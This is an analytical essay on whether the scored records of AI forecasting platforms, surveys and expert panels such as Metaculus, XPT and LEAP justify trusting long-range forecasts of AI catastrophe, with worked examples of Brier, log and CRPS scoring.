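# Do short-range AI forecasting records justify trust in long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe?

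## The inference from scored forecasts to unscored ones

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A typical Metaculus question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, concerned a set of very difficult mathematics problems and drew 293 forecasters. In early November 2025, the crowd forecast was a 14% chance, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). No AI system reached 85% in time, so Metaculus settled the question as No and scored the forecasts.

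Another question on the same site, posted by the user lbiii (2024), is *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. It closes on 1 January 2100. In late October 2025, the crowd of 76 forecasters put the probability at 2%.

Anyone who cites that 2% will have to explain why it should be believed, and an obvious answer is that this platform or these forecasters have been right before. But their record consists of questions like the one about mathematics. A long-range catastrophe forecast, as the term is used here, is a stated probability that AI will cause mass death or human extinction by a date decades away. The transfer claim is that skill shown on scored short-range questions carries over to such forecasts.

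### How a crowd forecast comes about

Anyone can sign up and enter a probability, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Users and staff propose questions, and moderators edit them until readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on what would count as a yes. Administrators later resolve the questions as yes, no or a number, but they mark a question Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear and annul it if the wording failed to anticipate what happened. Nobody gets a score in either case, so a scored record leaves out the questions that events made unanswerable. Metaculus acknowledges in its general FAQ that good questions become harder to write the further ahead they look.

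Metaculus combines the individual forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In Metaculus's example of a median, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the result is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the other two. Metaculus asks people for their probabilities, whereas traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if the event occurs, and the price serves as the forecast.

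A few wild answers barely move a median, which matters a great deal on the extinction question. In January 2025, when 44 people had forecast, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* displayed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. For both to be true, the upper half of the crowd must have averaged about 37%. So "the crowd says 1%" reported the median accurately but left out a large group of people who were very worried. On ordinary questions, Metaculus can justify using the median by how well it has scored. No such check exists for extinction, and using the mean of the same answers would have produced a headline figure nearly twenty times as high.

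### What the scores measure

The simplest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The FrontierMath forecast of 14% would score 0.14 squared, about 0.02, for that moment. For questions on all topics that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction and 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that weighted forecasters by past performance and adjusted for known biases. Metaculus retired the second aggregate in November 2024.

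The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score only from −0.01 to −0.001 if the event happens, but worsens it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it doesn't.

Suppose three people each forecast the same five questions, of which only the first resolves yes.

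| | Outcome | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| Questions 2 to 5 | no | 10% each | 20% each | 1% each |
| Brier score | | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.196 |
| Average log score | | −0.19 | −0.50 | −0.93 |

Ann's squared errors are 0.16 for one forecast (60% against 1) and 0.01 for each of the other four (10% against 0). They add up to 0.20, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.04.

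Ben gave each of the five events a 20% chance, and one of them happened. His calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur, is therefore perfect on these five questions. But he gave the event that happened the same probability as the four that didn't, so nobody could have used his forecasts to tell them apart. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. He only repeated the base rate, the frequency of events of this kind. Ann has discrimination, although five questions are far too few to judge her calibration.

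In late 2024, Metaculus ran a tournament that compared AI forecasting programs with a panel of professional forecasters. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that the best program and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to questions that resolved yes and lower probabilities to those that resolved no. The professionals' median forecast beat all 32 programs that had answered more than half of the weighted questions, and 29 of those differences were statistically significant.

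Carla treats everything as very unlikely. Her Brier score is a little better than that of someone who always says 50% (0.196 against 0.25), but her log score is clearly worse (−0.93 against −0.69) because it heavily penalizes her one confident miss. If the first question, which resolved yes, is removed, Carla's Brier score falls to 0.0001, Ann's to 0.01 and Ben's to 0.04, so Carla goes from the worst forecaster of the three to the best. Extinction questions create a similar problem because no one would be left to score a yes.

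### Why a correct "yes" can never pay

Forecasting platforms try to reward honesty by using proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can maximise the expected score only by stating a sincere belief. Metaculus illustrates this with a die roll. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a six is 17%. If the score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, claiming 5% earns 0.80 points on average, while stating 17% earns 0.72. Under the log score, which is proper, stating 17% does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for claiming 5%.

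The guarantee holds only if every outcome is scored. Metaculus's Baseline score is a log score rescaled so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. On an ordinary question, the honest answer of 10% scores +85 if the event doesn't happen and −232 if it does, for an expected score of about +53. An answer of 0.1%, the lowest Metaculus accepts, scores almost +100 or −897, for an expected score of about zero.

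If the event is the death of nearly everyone, only the first number in each pair can ever go to a living person. The honest answer then scores +85 and the lowest answer allowed scores almost +100, so the lowest answer always scores better, whatever the forecaster believes. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes an older version of the problem. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. A colleague who bet correctly on the whole world could not have collected, because nobody would have been left to pay or be paid.

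The lack of feedback is a bigger problem than the incentive to shade answers downwards. Fifteen points in the year 2100 can hardly tempt anyone, and most people who answer such questions presumably try to say what they think. On questions that settle within a year, forecasters find out when they were overconfident and adjust, and everyone else finds out whom to listen to. On this question, neither will happen in time to be useful.

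### Four premises

To get from a good record to a trustworthy long-range catastrophe forecast, the transfer claim needs the following to be true.

1. Forecasters do well on near-term questions about AI.
2. Their skill survives a forecast horizon of decades, the horizon being the time between making a forecast and the settling of its question.
3. It extends from common events to rare ones.
4. It extends to a kind of event that has never happened.

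Scored AI questions provide evidence about how well forecasters do in the near term and little else, and even near-term performance has to be judged against a comparison. The crowd forecast was at practically 100% when the GPT-5 question resolved yes in August 2025, but so much was public by then that this is not very impressive. Partly for this reason, Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole life, so a last-minute forecast adds little to a forecaster's score. It also publishes a Peer score, the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Because Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, a high one identifies the better forecasters in a group but doesn't show that the group as a whole is good.

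Metaculus planned to keep the GPT-5 question open for nine months, while lbiii's extinction question runs for more than 75 years, about a hundred times as long. Some of what makes a crowd accurate on short questions may be of little help on one that long. Metaculus attributes the Community Prediction's edge over most individuals to less noise, less bias and more frequent updating. Frequent updating helps when decisive news arrives every few weeks, but it isn't clear what news, other than the catastrophe itself, would be decisive for a question about catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has run tournaments on existential risk, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* treats the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as unsettled, listing it among the questions that forecasts for 2030 should help to answer. "Medium"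 there means five to eight years.

Rarity is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if the horizon were one year. Ann was skilled at telling a 60% event from a 10% event. Judging whether AI extinction deserves 2% or 0.2% requires much finer distinctions, and a forecaster needs a great many questions to reveal errors at such low probabilities. Even Ben's modest method of repeating past frequencies fails for an event without precedent, and critics and defenders disagree about which past cases, if any, could be used instead.

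There is still a serious case for the transfer claim. Metaculus describes prediction as a talent that persists over time and improves with practice, and notes that excellent forecasters often come from fields unrelated to forecasting. It also cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose work showed that aggregated public forecasts on geopolitics could beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If the talent consists of general habits, such as weighing evidence evenly and avoiding overconfidence, some of it probably carries over to longer horizons. But partial transfer is far from enough to justify trusting a particular number, and results across topics at horizons of months leave the last three premises untested.

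The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give about a 41% chance that all four are true. They are surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up. If a premise fails, there is one less reason to believe the forecast, but the forecast could still be right. The case for it would then depend on whatever arguments about AI its author can give.

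### Two uses of the same claim

People draw opposite conclusions from the transfer claim, depending on whose record they pick. Those who think the danger is small can cite superforecasters, who were selected for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave roughly a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%. On this argument, the superforecasters' lower estimate deserves more trust because they have the best records.

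*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post that looks for one dependable figure, is skeptical of that argument. It cites Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament as a superforecaster, and takes his account to support a suspicion that the people with very low numbers don't understand the problem of aligning AI with human aims. The post says this suspicion may be biased, and ends up unsure whether the tournament teaches anything. This reply is only partly satisfying, because although ignorance of the subject would be a good reason to discount a superforecaster, the same suspicion can be raised against anyone whose number one dislikes.

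Other forecasters have a record on AI itself. In 2023 Metaculus published an analysis of all the AI-related forecasts on its platform and presented the record as a source of useful insight into AI's future. The company was not arguing for a high estimate of catastrophe, but trusting the platform's open questions on the strength of that record could easily lead to one, because some of them imply figures well above the superforecasters'. As of November 2025, the Metaculus page for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) also listed a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point by 2100. In June 2026 the crowd forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that AI will be the cause of such a catastrophe if one occurs. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, more than four times the superforecasters' median for a similar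 event.

Individual records serve the same purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about his 2023 forecasting contest, singled out Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and, more tentatively, the forecaster Peter Wildeford as showing strong signs of real skill. All three have given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. But these are only three cases, from overlapping communities that read each other's work, so they are weak evidence.

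Some Metaculus forecasts of catastrophe are also low. *Is it so much to ask* found a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 on the site's busiest question about the subject. In the Ragnarök series, it found an implied 12.16% chance of a population decline of more than 95%, or 3.66% by the Metaculus Prediction. By November 2025, the roughly 1,700 forecasters on jzima's question had moved to 1% for extinction from any cause. The 76 forecasters on lbiii's question had just given a 2% chance that AI alone would reduce the human population below 5,000. These two answers are consistent if about half of such collapses would leave survivors who last until 2100, but a more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions. The track record that Metaculus advertises comes from other groups of forecasters answering other questions.

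Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly outside AI, so relying on their record means first assuming that skill in geopolitics carries over to AI. Forecasters with a scored record on AI don't need that assumption, but their record has to be good. Trusting either group's long-range forecasts then requires the same three steps, from months to decades, from common events to rare ones, and from familiar events to one that has never occurred. Evidence against any of these steps counts against both the superforecasters' 2% and the 9% from Metaculus.

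## The Metaculus crowd's scored record on AI questions

The transfer claim's first premise is that forecasters do well on near-term questions about AI, and a scored record can test this premise more directly than the others. Between 2021 and 2023, several people tested it on Metaculus's AI questions and came to different conclusions. They disagreed mainly about which questions to count and how well a forecaster with no knowledge of AI would have scored on them, and less about the arithmetic.

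### A first count in 2021

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed 259 AI questions on Metaculus and found 64 that had resolved and suited his analysis. He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's duration, because late forecasts often reflect news that has already settled the answer.

Of the 64 questions, 41 asked whether some development would occur by a given date, always less than a year away. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of so few happening would have been about 2.5%. But a general slowdown in AI research would delay many developments at once, so the questions weren't independent. Dillon found only weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress.

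The crowd's Brier score on the yes/no questions was 0.203. That is better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question, but slightly worse than the 0.196 earned by always answering 27%, the share of the developments that happened. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular development could therefore have beaten the crowd, though only with a lucky guess about the overall rate.

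Another 16 questions had numerical answers. For each, the crowd gave a middle range that should contain the true value half the time. Only two of the 16 results fell inside their ranges, and both were counts of papers published on a topic. If the ranges were well judged and the questions independent, two or fewer would do so about once in 500 tries. Eight results showed faster progress than the crowd forecast and eight showed slower progress, so the crowd was overconfident here rather than too optimistic about AI.

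### The charge of near-chance accuracy

In March 2023, an outside analyst compared Metaculus's record on AI questions with its record on all topics. Averaged over the time questions were open, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on all topics and 0.237 on AI. The analyst described the AI forecasts as close to random because 0.237 is close to 0.25, the score from always predicting 50%.

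The crowd's median forecast compared even less favorably with a fixed base rate. Always answering 36.5%, which the analyst gave as the average outcome of the AI questions, would have scored 0.232. The Metaculus Prediction did better on the same category, scoring 0.168. Forecasters on the site evidently had useful information about AI that a plain median of their answers did not capture.

On 30 May, Metaculus (2023) published a reply. The poor score of 0.237, it argued, came from a small subset of its AI questions, because the site filed such questions under several headings. Putting the headings together gave 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. (The 64 here are all yes/no questions, unlike Dillon's 64.)

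| | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

### Scoring a forecast of a number

On a numerical question, such as the top score on a benchmark at the end of the year, forecasters enter a whole probability distribution. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which turns the distribution into a long series of yes/no forecasts. After rescaling the question's range to run from 0 to 1, it takes the forecast probability that the result will be at or below 0.1, at or below 0.2, and so on for every point in between. Each of these probabilities gets a Brier score, and the CRPS is their average:

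CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a result at or below x, and o is the actual result. The term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was at or below x and 0 if it wasn't.

Suppose a forecaster is certain the result will be 0.6, and it turns out to be 0.5. The forecast is completely wrong for every threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 and completely right for all others, so the CRPS is 0.1. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the result lands in the middle and 0.333 if it lands at either end. The crowd's score of 0.096 is therefore about what a forecaster would get by naming a single number with certainty and missing by a tenth of the range.

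Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did considerably better on numerical questions than on yes/no questions. Directly comparing their scores, 0.096 on numerical questions and 0.207 on yes/no questions, exaggerates the difference because many of the thresholds in a CRPS are easy to predict. Comparing each score with its baseline is fairer and still supports the conclusion, since the crowd's error was 44% below the baseline on numerical questions and 17% below it on yes/no questions. Metaculus also resampled the numerical questions many times and found less than a 0.1% chance that the crowd would have scored as poorly as the baseline.

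But this baseline is easy to beat. It spreads the probability evenly over whatever range the question's author chose, so looking up the current value and extending the trend would usually do better. Metaculus didn't compare the crowd with a trend line, so its reply doesn't show how much the forecasters added to simple extrapolation.

In the discussion under the reply, Metaculus staff said that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, which is consistent with the overconfidence Dillon had noticed. The Metaculus Prediction added to the problem by pushing forecasts further towards the extremes. CRPS penalizes such errors mildly because it can never exceed 1, while the log score's penalty has no limit. The log score therefore matters more to anyone who wants to use this crowd's forecasts of extreme outcomes.

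### Why 64 questions settle so little

Metaculus argued that excellent forecasting can produce a score of 0.207 on the yes/no questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. This expected score is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. So even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score badly if many of the questions are uncertain, and Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

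Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each of the 64 events had a true probability equal to the crowd's average forecast for it. It repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions and computed the Brier score each time. The simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, but it scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The real score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

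The record is also compatible with rather poor calibration. Suppose six of the 64 questions had forecasts of about 70%. If the forecasts were right, three or fewer of the six events would still happen about a quarter of the time. If such events really happened only half the time, three would be the most likely count. Seeing three events would therefore not be enough to tell whether the crowd was well calibrated. Metaculus accepted this and claimed only that there were too few data to show bad calibration. The simulation also treats the questions as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

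Metaculus then wrongly argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated just by repeating the base rate, as Ben was in the earlier example.

Whether the crowd's score of 0.207 beats Ben's method depends on how many of the 64 questions resolved yes, which Metaculus's reply omits. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that about 70% of yes/no questions on the site resolve no. If the AI questions resolved no at the same rate, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, practically the same as the crowd. The Metaculus Prediction's 0.182 would still be clearly better.

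Even the gap between 0.207 and 0.25 is uncertain. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, scored twelve language models on Metaculus questions from 2024 and reported a standard error of about 0.01 for the best model on 464 questions. If the crowd's scores vary about as much from question to question, the standard error on 64 questions is between 0.02 and 0.03, and the crowd's long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.25.

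### A tournament with prize money

In 2023, Javier Prieto analyzed a more demanding set of questions for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. The forecasts came from a tournament with prizes, which should have encouraged careful forecasting, and the questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. He presented the conclusions as his own and warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked them.

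On Metaculus's log score for numerical questions, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero, and higher scores are better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero, while the worst quarter scored −0.165 or less.

Prieto described this as narrowly beating chance, and a Metaculus employee raised two objections. One was that even a perfect forecaster often scores worse than an even spread of probability across the possible outcomes. In a third of throws, for example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will have given the actual result less probability than an even spread would. A success rate of 70% is therefore better than it sounds.

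The other objection was that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. On a typical question, the closing forecast comes when the answer is nearly known. This difference probably explains a large part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17, so the gap is weaker evidence about forecasting AI than it first appears. For the same reason, the site-wide average is a poor guide to how well the crowd forecasts long before a question resolves.

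Overall, the forecasts had no clear lean towards fast or slow progress, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators. When a forecast was too high, it was often far too high, with the result more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median.

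One reading is that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto saw problems with this reading because some computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He was still about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to that point.

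Dillon had found weak evidence of the opposite bias two years earlier, on questions about whether developments would occur by a certain date. These results give no stable correction to apply to the crowd's forecasts, and they don't show whether its forecasts of catastrophe are too high or too low.

Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy with longer horizons, but mainly compared questions that resolved less than a year after closing with questions that took about two years. Brier scores broken down by horizon give a fuller picture. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, which mixed top forecasters and AI safety experts, had done much better, averaging 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions.

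### Capabilities, events and harm

What AI systems or their hardware will be able to do is a very different question from what people and institutions will do about AI, but Metaculus' reply gives a single score for both. That score covers questions on capabilities and hardware requirements, along with funding, legislation, company strategy, the popularity of research fields, adoption and export bans.

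The evidence that can be separated mostly concerns capabilities and other measurable trends. Most of Dillon's yes/no questions were about whether AI would reach some milestone, and all of Prieto's categories were quantities such as benchmark scores and computing power. Newer tournaments include more questions about events. In 2026, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a public share offering before 15 March, and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, which it was.

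Skill at predicting what AI systems can do doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting what people will do with them. In Dillon's sample, forecasters were sometimes wrong because nobody seemed to have attempted a task, or because a system met the technical criteria but its makers never submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. These forecasters may have judged the technology correctly and still got the outcome wrong. Forecasting catastrophe requires judging both what AI systems will be capable of and how people will use, restrict or lose control of them.

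None of the analyses reports how many resolved questions were about harm, and harm is not among the eight subjects that Metaculus lists. Metaculus has probably resolved some questions about accidents or misuse, but nobody has published a score for them as a group. No question about AI causing mass death can have resolved yes, because no such event has happened.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 analyses appear to be the last that scored Metaculus's AI questions separately. More recent results usually combine topics. Metaculus reports that its Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site-wide leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Across all subjects combined, the crowd's median forecast has therefore outscored nearly all individual forecasters.

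Metaculus's public track record page lets readers choose a category, but the scores also depend on when the page scores the forecasts. On questions of all kinds that had resolved by March 2023, the Community Prediction's Brier score was about 0.126 averaged over the life of the questions and 0.092 at resolution.

Lu's results offer some support for Metaculus's suspicion that AI questions are unusually hard. All twelve language models scored worse on science and technology, the category closest to AI, than on politics. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.149 on science and technology and 0.120 on politics. The crowd may therefore have scored poorly on AI partly because the questions were harder. It is fair to allow for this difficulty when ranking forecasters, but doing so doesn't make their forecasts about AI more accurate.

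The Metaculus questions that bear most directly on the future of AI remain unscored. According to the site's question list, about 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and about 1,900 have forecast when the first general one will. Both questions were still open in July 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to a survey outside Metaculus on 2025 benchmarks underestimated the result on one of them, the cybersecurity test Cybench, by 20 percentage points.

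Automated forecasters have caught up with the human crowd. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the tournament that ran from January to April, a team of the ten best programs trailed ten professionals by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters then gave a program a 15% chance of winning the site's summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a program won on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with one of the competing firms, cautions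 that such tournaments resemble exhibition matches more than strict head-to-head tests. The programs earned their scores on the same kind of short-range questions as the humans, so trusting a catastrophe forecast because a program made it still depends on the claim that short-range accuracy transfers to long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats how far the programs' success will decline on other kinds of questions as an open problem.

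### How far the first premise holds

The first premise holds in a modest form. The Metaculus crowd had information about measurable trends in AI, since its numerical forecasts were much better than an even spread of probability. On yes/no questions, which are closer in form to a question about extinction, its median did about as well as repeating a base rate. The Metaculus Prediction did better, but Metaculus retired it in 2024. The 9% chance of an AI catastrophe implied by Metaculus's open questions comes from the crowd median, which had the weaker record on yes/no questions about AI.

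Estimating the crowd's Brier score to within 0.02 would take three or four hundred resolved yes/no questions about AI, if scores vary as much as they did in Lu's sample. That is several times as many as Metaculus had in 2023, but it could plausibly collect that many within a few years.

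## Expert panels, surveys and published scenarios scored against AI progress

Unlike Metaculus, some organizations choose their forecasters or publish forecasts under their own names. Many of these forecasts are recent enough to cover current AI systems. Some badly underestimated progress, and others overestimated it. Based on the underestimates, some people argue that forecasters who failed to see how capable AI would become are probably also underestimating how dangerous it will be.

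### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

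For most quantities, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. The median expert, for example, expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and sees a 75% chance that the figure will be at least 9%. But the experts disagree a great deal. The most optimistic quarter think AI-discovered drugs will bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expect less than 10%.

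Most LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040, but two questions about programming already allow a partial check. One asked for the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. In late 2025, the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median forecast for 2030 almost five years early.

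The benchmark's problems change over time, and scores on later sets may be lower, but the institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or higher. A reader pointed out below the institute's post that GPT-5.2 was scored on a set with only 15 hard problems, of which it solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The forecast was therefore very probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure by how much.

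The other question used a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for the longest such horizon by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

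The public's median was thus already too low, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record with more than seven months left in the year. The experts' forecast was close to the past trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every seven months from its May value, it would reach between six and seven hours by the end of the year. But Mythos may have been unusually far ahead of the trend, in which case growth could be slower for a while.

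Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year, but by early March she considered her number clearly too conservative, as she recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Earlier forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that XPT superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad only a 2.3% chance, and Prieto had found that Metaculus forecasts on benchmarks were too low.

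Some LEAP answers can't be scored as probabilities. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of the others to call it rapid. The institute revised its wording, as a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

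### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, surveyed a very different group about what would happen in 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes like human extinction. The short-range record of people like these is the one most likely to support high catastrophe forecasts, if any record can.

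Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
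| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much better than LEAP's forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, but respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and expected over three times as much public concern as there was. Their nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, and these errors happened to cancel out in the overall median.

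About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained it, with the lowest share, 58%, on the revenue question. These respondents were far better calibrated than Dillon found the Metaculus crowd to be, but there were only seven outcomes, and many respondents were right or wrong together.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would transform the world within five years, yet a year of benchmark results barely distinguished between them, which is a reason not to read too much into short-range success.

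Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for an increase from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same increase in model autonomy, the ability to act without human control. Both increases happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median forecast was only 30% for an increase from medium to high, which also happened. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill. Epoch AI attributes the low third forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much AI could help people without expert training to create such a threat. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI removed that category.

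### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems fully automate programming at a leading company and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans, during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* relied on the transfer claim when it recommended the scenario by citing the record of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 had turned out largely right.

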